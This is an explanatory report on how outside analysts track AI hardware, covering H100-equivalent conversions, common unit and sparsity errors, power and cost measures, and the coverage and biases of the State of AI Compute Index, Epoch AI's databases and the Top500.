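# Compute indices and hardware-cluster tracking as data on the AI industry

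## What compute data count, and in what units

Compute indices and hardware-cluster databases are public estimates of how much computing hardware the AI industry has, where it is, who owns it and who uses it. Analysts outside the AI companies compile them from earnings reports, news stories, building permits, customs records and satellite photographs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, produces most of the databases. Stanford University's AI Index and the British government cite its work.

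Compute indices and cluster trackers count AI chips, which are processors built for machine-learning arithmetic. Training a model (adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data) and inference (running the finished model for users) both consist mainly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does many of these at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the most common kind. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. A cluster is a set of AI chips on one campus, usually on a network that lets them work on one job. A data center, or site, is one or more nearby buildings with a common hardware owner or operator, and it may hold one or more clusters. People in the field call the capacity of all this hardware "compute".

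### Why outsiders count hardware

A developer with more chips can train larger models and run more of the experiments that lead to the next ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* gives this as a reason for tracking hardware. It adds the practical reason that construction is a concrete sign of how fast capacity is growing, available well before any model runs in the building.

AI models have become harder to study from outside. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model), dataset sizes or training times for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Of the 95 notable models the survey lists for 2025, 80 were released without their training code. Disclosure is not much better for models that anyone can download. In 2026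 Hugging Face, which hosts most of them, searched the documentation of the 4,000 most popular models on its platform for the hardware behind them, and found that hardware choices vary widely and are seldom disclosed (*AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*). For instance, the press has widely reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek's own model documentation does not mention it.

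Hardware on this scale is difficult to conceal. Cooling fans stand in rows outside the buildings, backup diesel generators need air-quality permits, and publicly traded chipmakers have to report their revenue. These sources set an upper limit on what a developer could have done with its chips, which is enough to answer some questions, but they don't show what the developer did.

### Chips, operations and H100-equivalents

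The number of data centers would be the easiest measure of compute to collect and the least useful. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but cautions that such counts ignore the facilities' size and computing capacity.

Counting chips is better, though it gives weak and strong chips equal weight. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the chips but over 66% of the computing capacity, so its share is some 16 percentage points higher when measured by capacity.

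Capacity is usually measured as a speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A FLOP/s figure means little without the precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

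Quantities like these are awkward to read, so analysts restate them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed:

H100e = number of chips × (8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

*AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of shipments, explains that it compares chips at 8-bit precision because large developers now train at that precision and 8-bit inference is widespread. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rates its Trainium2 chip at 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so each Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100 equivalents (H100e). A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI places roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips on one Amazon campus in Indiana, which comes to about 460,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 470,000.

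Converting the GB200, from the Nvidia generation after the H100, to H100e takes one more step. Nvidia gives an 8-bit speed of 720 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second) for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 10 petaFLOPS each. That speed requires a special mode of operation, which the next part explains. The ordinary speed is half that, or 5,000 trillion operations per second per GPU, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the same figure. Dividing it by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 2.53 H100e.

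H100e compares chips by their advertised arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It leaves out memory, which matters a lot for inference because chips often wait on it. Nvidia's H200 counts as 1.00 H100e because it does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35. In *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, Google Cloud warns customers who compare chips by advertised FLOPS that software quality and the links between chips also matter. These omissions are large enough to change growth rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page carried a new index that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps)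 grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Measuring speed at 8 bits usually distorts comparisons between chips only a little, because most chips speed up in proportion as precision falls. Amazon's Trainium3 is an exception. Based on the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, it counts as 1.27 H100e, nearly double its predecessor, although the two chips are almost equally fast at 16 bits. Conversely, H100e rates Nvidia's B200 and B300 as equal, although the B300 is 50% faster on 4-bit numbers.

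### Errors of a factor of two

The special mode, called sparsity, lets a chip skip multiplications by zero when enough of a model's values are zero and the zeros fall in a regular pattern. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, and notes at the foot of the data sheet that speeds without it are half as high. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity. Dividing a GB200 GPU's speed with sparsity by the H100's speed without it gives 5.05 H100e, which is twice the correct figure. The H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity, 1,979 trillion operations per second, also appears in Nvidia's table as its 16-bit speed with sparsity, so it is easy to take the right number from the wrong line. Sparsity does not always double the advertised speed. AWS advertises the Trainium2 at 1.3 petaFLOPS without sparsity and up to 5.2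 with it.

Chip names cause as much confusion. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip", a board that joins two GPUs to one ordinary processor. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Each GPU is a package of two dies (separate pieces of silicon), so the rack has 144 dies. If a newspaper reports a cluster of "50,000 GB200s", the cluster has about 126,000 H100e if the 50,000 are GPUs, or 253,000 if they are superchips. A reader who assumes superchips and also forgets about sparsity would get 505,000. Epoch AI has found that such reports usually refer to GPUs, but it checks each case against other evidence because the phrase is ambiguous.

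Published figures can also contain unit errors. A Tom's Hardware comparison table lists the Trainium2's 8-bit speed as 1,299 petaFLOPS, a thousand times too high.

### Watts and dollars

Companies often describe a site or a fleet in megawatts or gigawatts, but the figure depends on where along the electricity supply they measured. The lowest figure is the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the maker's rating for one chip, which is 700 watts for an H100. The ordinary processors, memory and networking in the server bring the draw to 1,275 watts per GPU in the usual configuration. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.14 to account for the remaining computing equipment, which gives 1,453 watts of IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone.

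Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses for the whole site. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Operators normally publish an annual average (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), but sizing a site requires the ratio at peak load, which is higher because hot days need more cooling. Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. At those ratios, an H100 accounts for 1,740 to 2,030 watts, the largest of its three defensible power figures and up to nearly three times the smallest.

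World totals also depend on which kind of power is counted. Stanford HAI puts AI data center capacity at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which it gets by multiplying the chips' rated power, 11.8 gigawatts, by about 2.5. Epoch AI's sales database describes the total as "roughly twice" the chips' rated power, which would make it almost 6 gigawatts lower. Company statements can be unclear too. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 without saying whether this was IT power or facility power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% probability to IT power. If OpenAI meant facility power, its computing equipment drew less by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7.

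Power capacity also doesn't show how old the chips are, and newer chips do more computing per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s (69,000 H100e) or about 48,000 GB200 GPUs (121,000 H100e). This is why Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* shows OpenAI's computing power growing about fourfold each year in 2024 and 2025 while its power capacity tripled.

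Dollar figures can refer to different purchases. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers spent about $53 billion in 2025 on components for their AI chips. Buyers pay more than this production cost. The sales database values Nvidia chips at the customer's price, but values the TPUs Google keeps at what Google pays its suppliers, so a billion dollars of TPUs and a billion dollars of Nvidia GPUs are different amounts of hardware, even before accounting for speed. A complete data center costs more than its chips. Epoch AI uses a figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. This is equivalent to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

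### Capacity, work and whose chips they are

All of these units measure what hardware could do. The work it has done is a number of FLOP, and for one model the total is its training compute:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

A hundred thousand H100s running at full 8-bit speed for 90 days would perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If they averaged 40% of peak, an assumption for illustration, they would perform 6 × 10²⁶. Capacity data supply only the number of chips and their peak speed. They cannot show how long a training run lasted, or whether the chips were serving customers at the time.

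Epoch AI's sales database counts chips on delivery, but installation takes time, so some of the chips it counts may not be running yet. It helps to distinguish deployed chips, which are in operation, from installing chips, which are being put in place, and announced chips, which have only been promised or ordered. Chips for a future gigawatt campus count as announced, even if the contract is firm.

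Computing capacity can be attributed to its owner, operator or user. The owner holds title to the chips, the operator runs the site, and the user is the developer whose workloads run on the chips. At the Indiana campus, Amazon owns the Trainium chips and Anthropic is the sole or main user. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the data center company Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle supplies the computing as a cloud service, and OpenAI uses it. A ranking by owner credits this capacity to Amazon and Oracle, while a ranking by user credits it to Anthropic and OpenAI, which own virtually none of the chips they depend on. Both rankings can be correct, but adding them would count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore treats the amount of compute, its ownership and its use as separate questions, with a database for each.

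### The main public sources

Two of the sources in the table below are independent of Epoch AI: the State of AI Compute Index, from the investment firm Air Street Capital and the search company Zeta Alpha, and the Top500, a long-running ranking of supercomputers. Epoch AI publishes the rest except the AI Index, which takes its figures on chips and power from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two does not confirm those figures. Several of the other sources draw on Epoch AI's sales database, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon, according to Epoch AI's latest description. The speeds used in the conversions come from Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* catalogue.

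| Source | What it counts | Evidence | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Compute Index | Cluster sizes; research papers that name each chip | Announcements, papers | Air Street Capital, Zeta Alpha |
| Top500 | The 500 fastest supercomputers on a standard test | Results that owners submit | Top500 project |
| GPU Clusters | More than 500 large clusters | Public reports | Epoch AI |
| AI Data Centers | Power, H100e and cost of each site | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Epoch AI |
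| AI Chip Sales | Chips delivered, by designer and model | Revenue, disclosures, analysts' estimates | Epoch AI |
| AI Chip Owners | H100e by owner | Several, including site analyses for xAI and Amazon | Epoch AI |
| AI Chip Users | H100e by developer | Disclosed power, cloud spending | Epoch AI |
| AI Chip Imports | Compute by country | Customs and production records | Epoch AI |
| Machine Learning Hardware | Speed, power and price of over 180 chips | Makers' data sheets, price archives | Epoch AI |
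| AI Index | Yearly totals of compute and power | Mainly Epoch AI's data | Stanford HAI |

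## The State of AI Compute Index

The State of AI Compute Index belongs to the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field by Nathan Benaich, who founded Air Street Capital. The firm launched the index in 2022 with Zeta Alpha, according to Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*. (Air Street Press is the firm's newsletter.)

The index has three parts. The cluster charts show how many Nvidia GPUs named companies and research centers have. The citation charts show how often AI research papers mention each kind of chip. A chart added in July 2026 shows how many gigawatts of computing capacity OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted for.

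Benaich has financial interests in the industry he measures. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) names several AI companies he has invested in, including the self-driving developer Wayve. Air Street Press has written about his firm's partnership with Nvidia in a £2 billion push for British AI. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the 2025 report, says that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them. Benaich says in *State of AI Report* that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors the work. There is no sign that these ties have changed a count. The index names a source for most of its entries, so readers can check them.

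### How the cluster charts count

The cluster charts cover only Nvidia's data-center GPUs, so they leave out the Trainium campus in Indiana and every Google TPU. One chart covers the A100, from the generation before Hopper, and another covers the Hopper generation (the H100, the H200 and the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a CPU). Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has two charts, one for B200 and B300 GPUs in conventional servers and one for the Grace-Blackwell GB200 and GB300.

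State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* lists the entries behind the October 2026 edition and sets out the index's rules. It counts an NVL72 rack as 72 GPUs, although it mistakenly calls them "GPU dies".

Each system appears once, under its owner or operator, which prevents double counting. Anthropic has leased Colossus 1, a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, since May 2026, but the chart credits the chips to xAI. Renters get no bars of their own, so OpenAI and Anthropic have none, because their cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity they use, as Epoch AI points out. The chips they use appear in the charts only when a cloud company discloses a number.

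Cloud companies often don't disclose how many GPUs they rent out. The index lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft among such providers of B200s or B300s, and its compilers don't guess the missing counts. They do accept outside estimates for some large private fleets. Counts for national research computers are exact because the centers publish them.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) classes each system as deployed, installing or announced. It printed totals for July. The October edition prints none, but its entries add up to the figures below.

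| Chips | Deployed, July 2026 | Deployed, October 2026 | Installing, July 2026 | Announced, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 41,208 | 43,784 | – | – |
| H100, H200, GH200 | 460,904 | 484,984 | 1,328 | – |
| B200, B300 | 20,024 | 43,944 | – | 50,000 or more |
| GB200, GB300 | 100,128 | 589,648 or more | 308,640 | 1.66 million |

The last October figure is a minimum because the list gives no status for seven further Grace-Blackwell entries, which total 98,872 GPUs. If all seven are running, the October total is 688,520. This excludes an eighth entry without a status, the Saudi company HUMAIN, because the July edition described it as a future project.

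A few private fleets make up most of the Hopper and Grace-Blackwell totals. Colossus 1 alone has 200,000 of the deployed Hopper GPUs. Government and university machines are 13 of the 25 deployed Hopper entries but hold only about 63,000 GPUs, or 13% of the total. Their counts are the most accurate but have the least effect on the sum. Many of these machines are European, because Europe's public computing centers publish their counts. A ranking of countries based on the charts would therefore place European ones too high.

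### What share of Nvidia's chips the charts hold

These totals are a small share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, figures that Epoch AI uses to check its own sales model. The Hopper totals equal 11.5% of that 4 million for July and 12.1% for October. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Blackwell had largely displaced the H100 and H200 in Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025, so Hopper shipments have probably not grown much beyond 4 million, and 12% is a fair estimate of coverage.

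Coverage that low is normal for lists built from public disclosures. *GPU Clusters*, a larger database that Epoch AI has since retired, covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025.

Coverage of Blackwell was much worse. The two Blackwell charts listed 120,152 deployed GPUs in July, 4.0% of the 3 million that Nvidia had already shipped nine months earlier. The true share was lower because Nvidia kept shipping. By October the charts listed at least 633,592, but 550,000 came from one entry, xAI's Colossus 2, which the July edition had listed at roughly 110,000 GPUs with installation still under way. The remaining 83,592 are less than 3% of the 3 million.

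This matters for Air Street Press's conclusion in July that Hopper is the installed base while Grace-Blackwell "has only just begun to land". It based this on the chart, in which just under 5% of the tracked Grace-Blackwell GPUs were deployed and about 80% were only announced. For the conclusion to hold across the industry, well over 90% of the Blackwell GPUs that customers had received by October 2025 would have to have sat idle until the following July. Installation takes time, but it would hardly delay that many chips for that long.

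Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell made up about half of the peak computing capacity of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Even if each Blackwell GPU counted as only two H100e, below the GB200's 2.53, the 3 million shipped by October 2025 would already have exceeded the capacity of all 4 million Hoppers. The October source list also cites documents that predate the July edition and contradict it. Lambda, a GPU cloud company, wrote on March 31 that its cluster of 10,000 GB300s was in production, and a SpaceX prospectus from June 12 reported 220,000 GPUs online at Colossus 2, more than twice the July chart's deployed total.

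The July proportions are biased because companies have more reason to publicize a plan than a finished installation. A government or a young cloud company announces a target GPU count, which helps it attract money and customers. A large cloud company can install hundreds of thousands of GPUs without ever publishing a number, in which case the index's rules leave them off the chart, even though announced plans are included.

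For example, Microsoft's only Hopper entry is Eagle, a machine with 14,400 H100s that it submitted to the Top500 ranking. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, relies on estimates that Microsoft and Meta each received 150,000 H100s in 2023 alone.

The index has also changed what it counts for Meta. In early 2024 it used a statement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, and about 600,000 H100e including its other GPUs (Air Street Press, 2024). The October 2026 chart gives Meta 49,152 H100s, the total for two clusters of 24,576 that Meta's engineers described on their blog. Both figures can be right, since the larger was a plan for the whole company and the smaller counts only two clusters. But a reader comparing the two editions would think Meta had lost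 86% of its H100s. If Meta met its plan and the chart showed the whole fleet, the Hopper total would rise to about 786,000 and coverage to about 20%.

### How entries change between editions

Some of the changes between July and October are corrections. In July, Air Street Press reported that the French developer Mistral's cluster of 13,800 GB300s had gone "from installing to live". The October list classes it as installing again. The latest evidence cited there is a March remark by Mistral's chief technology officer that the company was still stabilizing the first batch. The compilers found no confirmation that the cluster had started up by its target date at the end of June.

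The compilers also removed a planned cluster of 36,000 GB200s in Malaysia, which the Wall Street Journal had reported. Aolani Cloud was to own the cluster and rent it to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. On September 21 Aolani announced that 22,000 new GPUs in early 2027 would bring its total to over 48,000. That implies it has about 26,000 GPUs of all kinds today, too few to include the planned 36,000.

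Two other projects are still listed as announced, although their planned dates have passed without confirmation. The British data center company Nscale was due to start service with 2,304 GB200s at Glomfjord, Norway, on August 30, 2025, and 13 months later the compilers had found no confirmation that it did. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center planned to install 1,920 Blackwell GPUs in the first half of 2026. Stargate Norway, listed in the July edition with 100,000 announced GPUs, is missing from the October list without explanation.

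The announced total depends heavily on a few projects like these. At their full targets, HUMAIN (up to 600,000 GPUs), the Stargate site in Abilene (450,000), South Korea's national program (260,000) and Nscale's commitment to Microsoft (200,000) add up to 1.51 million GPUs, about three-quarters of everything the July chart showed as installing or announced. Removing any one of them would change the total by more than all of that month's confirmed deployments combined.

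The compilers are much stricter about what counts as deployed. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene between June and August and had handed over six of the eight buildings. The October list classifies those GPUs as installing, because delivery is not operation, and therefore shows no deployed GPUs at a site that OpenAI uses. This is defensible for any single entry, but across the whole chart it makes the deployed total too low, while the targets make the announced total too high.

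Totals also rise when the compilers find hardware that was already running, so the change between two editions is a poor measure of how much hardware companies installed in between. The index describes the A100 as a legacy chip with no new installations, yet its total went up by 2,576 between July and October. This matches the combined size of two entries in the October list: about 2,000 A100s at the Japanese company SoftBank, which has run them since September 2023, and 576 in the Swiss research computer Alps. The B200 and B300 total more than doubled, partly for the same reason. It now includes 4,000 B200s that the cloud company Nebius launched in Israel the previous October, and smaller systems that started running in January and May.

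Errors can persist for some time. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* listed Berzelius, a Swedish university computer, as having 752 H100s. The October 2026 chart lists the same 752 GPUs as A100s and cites an earlier edition of the index as its source.

Tesla's 66,000 on the Hopper chart is a figure in H100-equivalents, not a count of chips, according to State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, the page that carries the charts. South Korea's 260,000 appears on a chart that is supposed to count GB200s and GB300s, but it is a national total covering the government and several companies, and it includes a different Nvidia product, the RTX PRO 6000. According to the source list, it also includes the 7,656 deployed B200s shown for the Korean company NHN Cloud on the standalone Blackwell chart, so adding the two charts together counts those chips twice.

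### Chips named in research papers

Zeta Alpha counts citations by searching its index of AI papers for chip names. According to *State of AI Report*, Zeta Alpha's post on an early edition, the search excludes GitHub documentation and Hugging Face pages. Each mention has equal weight, so a student who used one A100 adds as much to the count as a company that used ten thousand.

A paper that names several chips may also count more than once. The 2025 edition described its total as a number of papers, but the July 2026 edition uses the term "chip-citation counts". The number of papers could be much smaller than the number of chip citations. An analysis of research topics in the 2025 edition covered 6,356 papers from the first five months of that year. This is a rate of about 15,000 a year, compared with the projected total of 43,300 for 2025. Air Street Press doesn't say whether the 6,356 papers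 were a sample.

For an unfinished year, the compilers take the count so far and add a projection for the remaining months, adjusted for how many papers usually appear then. The July 2026 edition used counts up to June 1 and projected 49,339 for the full year, up 10.7% from 2025. Nvidia chips accounted for 44,715 of these, or about 91%. Mentions of the H100 and H200 were up 111% to 9,823, and mentions of Google's TPUs were down 7%.

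The 2025 projections were fairly accurate for Nvidia but not for AMD, its closest rival. In June 2025 the compilers expected 38,735 mentions of Nvidia chips that year. The growth rate in the July 2026 edition implies a final count of about 40,300, so the projection was 4% too low. The compilers also expected AMD mentions to grow by nearly 100% in 2025, but they fell slightly, from 264 in 2024 to 251. The July 2026 edition again projects that AMD mentions will nearly double, to 472. Given the 2025 error, that projection and the projected 7% fall for TPUs deserve little weight until the year is over.

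Zeta Alpha's TPU counts are erratic, with 257 papers in 2022, 167 in 2023 and 1,702 in 2024. The tenfold rise in 2024 looks more like a change in the search, or in which papers it covered, than in the use of TPUs, though Air Street Press presents it as growth.

Air Street Press has long argued that citations are a leading indicator of industry usage, because researchers adopt chips early. For the most powerful chips, citations lag usage instead. The forum post cited above estimates that Nvidia produced the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2023, but only 160 papers named the H100 that year, according to Air Street Press. Mentions of the H100 and H200 were still doubling in 2026, when Nvidia's customers were mostly buying Blackwell. Blackwell had 902 projected mentions for 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's total, when it made up about half of the computing capacity ever sold.

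Much of the lag arises because a company has to install the chips before researchers can get access to them, run experiments, write them up and publish. In the 2025 edition, Air Street Press estimated that work begun on H100 and H200 clusters in late 2024 would appear in late 2025. Universities also keep chips for longer than leading developers do. The A100 came out in 2020 and is still the most cited chip, with 15,327 projected mentions for 2026. For the V100 and later designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in training a frontier model.

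Papers also reflect the equipment that researchers own. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has 6,557 projected mentions for 2026, two-thirds as many as the H100 and H200 together. Apple's chips have 998, more than twice AMD's number, which Air Street Press attributes to people running models on their own Macs. For chips from startups, the counts are even weaker evidence about customers, because almost all papers that use them have an author from the startup.

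The index's largest gap is work that is never published, or is published without naming a chip. Leading companies publish less of their best research than they used to. Researchers who use a model through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's servers) usually don't know what hardware it runs on, so they can't report it. Citation counts can therefore be misleading. Citations of TPUs, for example, were heading for a 7% fall while Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

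The survey of 4,000 downloadable models by Hugging Face gives some idea of how much goes unreported. The researchers searched each model's documentation page, any linked paper and any code repository for signs of the chips used in training. Clear signs, such as a reference to Nvidia's programming system CUDA, were classified automatically, and a language model judged the weaker ones. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, and no sign of any chip for more than 40%. The true rate of disclosure may be lower, since code that mentions CUDA shows that a model can run on Nvidia chips but not necessarily that it was trained on them. Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models has training hardware for only 38% of the closed ones, and not all of that information comes from the developers.

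Nvidia's 91% is therefore its share of the chips that authors name in published research. Its share of computing capacity is a separate measure, estimated at over 66% in late 2025 (section 1). Citation counts are better suited to studying research practice. In the 2025 edition, for example, robotics papers named Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for machines and vehicles, far more often than AI papers in general did. Even these comparisons can be unreliable, because the compilers included pairings of chip and topic with as few as three papers.

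### Contracted gigawatts

The chart of contracted compute covers developers who rent their compute, which the cluster charts leave out. It includes only deals that state a number of gigawatts and sorts them by chip designer. In July it showed 26 gigawatts for OpenAI and 6 for Anthropic. The figures in the October chart notes add up to about 28.75 gigawatts for OpenAI and 13.3 for Anthropic.

| Developer | Supplier | Gigawatts | Form |
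|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia | at least 10 | letter of intent |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10, through 2029 | term sheet |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 | commitment |
| OpenAI | AWS (Trainium) | about 2 | part of an eight-year agreement |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | 0.75 | signed agreement |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom (TPU) | 5 | Anthropic's own statement |
| Anthropic | AWS (Trainium) | up to 5 | ceiling |
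| Anthropic | AMD | up to 2, from 2027 | ceiling |
| Anthropic | Microsoft Azure (Nvidia) | up to 1 | ceiling |
| Anthropic | xAI's Colossus 1 (Nvidia) | more than 0.3 | lease |

"Contracted" is too strong a word for much of this capacity. Letters of intent and term sheets account for 20 of OpenAI's 28.75 gigawatts. A letter of intent records that two companies plan to make a deal, and a term sheet sets out the main conditions of a contract they have yet to complete. Neither normally obliges anyone to build or buy the full amount.

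Anthropic's total has a different weakness. Of its 13.3 gigawatts, 8 come from deals for "up to" a stated amount. A deal for "up to" 5 gigawatts may be fulfilled at 2, depending on terms that the companies have not published. The total is therefore the most Anthropic could receive if every supplier delivered everything, and there is no matching figure for the minimum.

The chart's totals also omit deals stated in dollars. These include OpenAI's agreements to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $22.4 billion from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, as well as Anthropic's $30 billion agreement with Microsoft. The "up to 1 gigawatt" in the table is in addition to Anthropic's $30 billion agreement.

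Including every deal would risk double counting, because chip deals and data center deals can cover the same capacity. If Nvidia promises OpenAI 10 gigawatts of systems and Oracle promises it 4.5 gigawatts of data centers full of Nvidia GPUs, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 14.5 gigawatts. The OpenAI total in the chart notes excludes the Oracle deal. It also excludes an 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio, equal to more than a quarter of that total, because no source says whether the campus is part of Nvidia's 10 gigawatts or additional to them.

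As with the cluster charts, a rise between editions may not reflect new deals. OpenAI's total grew by 2.75 gigawatts after July, but all of the increase came from agreements with Cerebras and AWS that date from January and February 2026. Anthropic's July 22 agreement with AMD was new.

None of these figures measures the capacity a developer has now. The deals run for years, some of the chips don't exist yet, and most announcements don't specify whether they mean IT power or facility power. OpenAI's 28.75 gigawatts is about 15 times the 1.9 gigawatts it disclosed for the end of 2025. According to Benaich, CoreWeave reported that its own sites had 1.5 gigawatts of active power at the end of June 2026 and 4.2 gigawatts under contract by August 11.

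The chart is more informative about whose chips the developers intend to use. Nvidia's chips account for about 11.3 of the 42 gigawatts, or 27%, compared with 91% of chip mentions in research papers.

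## Databases of clusters compiled from public reports

Eagle, Microsoft's only Hopper machine in the State of AI index, also appears in the Top500, the oldest public ranking of large computers. The Top500 began in 1993 and publishes a new list every June and November. To enter a computer, its owner runs a test called High Performance Linpack (HPL) and submits the result. HPL times the computer as it solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic.

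### Why the Top500 misses most AI clusters

Neither the entry rule nor the test suits AI clusters. Running HPL takes a machine away from training models or serving customers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) add in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that cloud companies prefer not to let competitors know how many large clusters they have, and can publicize one on a company blog if they want attention.

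TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists Eagle as the only machine from a cloud company in the June 2026 top ten. It placed seventh with 0.56 exaflop/s (billion billion operations per second). xAI's Colossus 1 was not in the top ten, although it has nearly 14 times as many GPUs as Eagle. If its GPUs ran HPL, the benchmark used for the ranking, as fast as Eagle's, it would score about 7.8 exaflop/s, more than three times the top score of 2.2.

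Another problem with HPL is that it measures 64-bit speed, which is a poor guide to a computer's speed on the 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers that AI developers use. On HPL, Eagle is 27% faster than Fugaku, a Japanese machine without GPUs, but at 8-bit precision it is nearly seven times as fast.

The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, is another example. It runs on ordinary processors and has no AI chips. On HPL-MxP, a version of the test that allows lower precision, it ranks fourth with 7.9 exaflop/s, less than half the score of El Capitan in the United States.

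Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid American sanctions, according to Pilz and colleagues. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China still had several machines of about one exaflop/s or more outside the ranking. LineShine entered the ranking in June 2026, but no other big Chinese system had followed by November, according to TOP500 (2026).

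The November 2026 Top500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and the same top ten as in June. A year earlier, The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) had called that autumn's list the weakest for new machines since the trade site began tracking them in June 2024. The low turnover can't be due to a lack of new hardware, because Nvidia shipped millions of AI chips over the same period, but the companies that bought most of them don't take part in the list.

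### How Epoch AI's dataset chose its entries

To fill this gap, Pilz and colleagues at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI collected data on 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 older ones. Epoch AI first published the data as "AI Supercomputers" and later renamed the dataset GPU Clusters, because some of the machines do other work or lack the networking that demanding AI jobs need.

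Each entry is a cluster of AI chips on a single campus. The researchers considered three other definitions: a single building, a fixed radius, or any set of chips able to train a large model together. They chose the campus because public reports rarely describe the network between buildings, let alone between sites. The dataset therefore doesn't show when a developer used clusters on several campuses for one training run, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0.

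To be included, a cluster must also have at least 1% of the peak performance of the largest known cluster on the day it starts operating. When Colossus 1 reached 200,000 chips in early 2025, this threshold rose to 2,000 H100e. Epoch AI later fixed it at 1,000 H100s for all systems built after 2024. The changing threshold kept the work manageable, but if a university bought clusters of the same size in 2019 and 2024, the database could include only the earlier one.

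To find candidates, the researchers divided the years from 2019 to early 2025 into 12-day windows and ran nine Google searches for each, with terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster". They took up to 160 results per window, which produced more than 20,000 different web pages. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the names of any clusters from each page, and the type and number of chips. After they removed repeats, about 2,500 possible clusters remained.

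Three of the nine search terms named Nvidia chips (the V100, A100 and H100), and none named Google's or Amazon's. The researchers acknowledge that this may have slightly raised their coverage of those three chips. They also searched country by country and drew on other lists, including the Top500 and Epoch AI's database of notable models. The Top500 lists how many cores a machine's accelerators have in total, so they divided this by the number of cores per chip to get a chip count.

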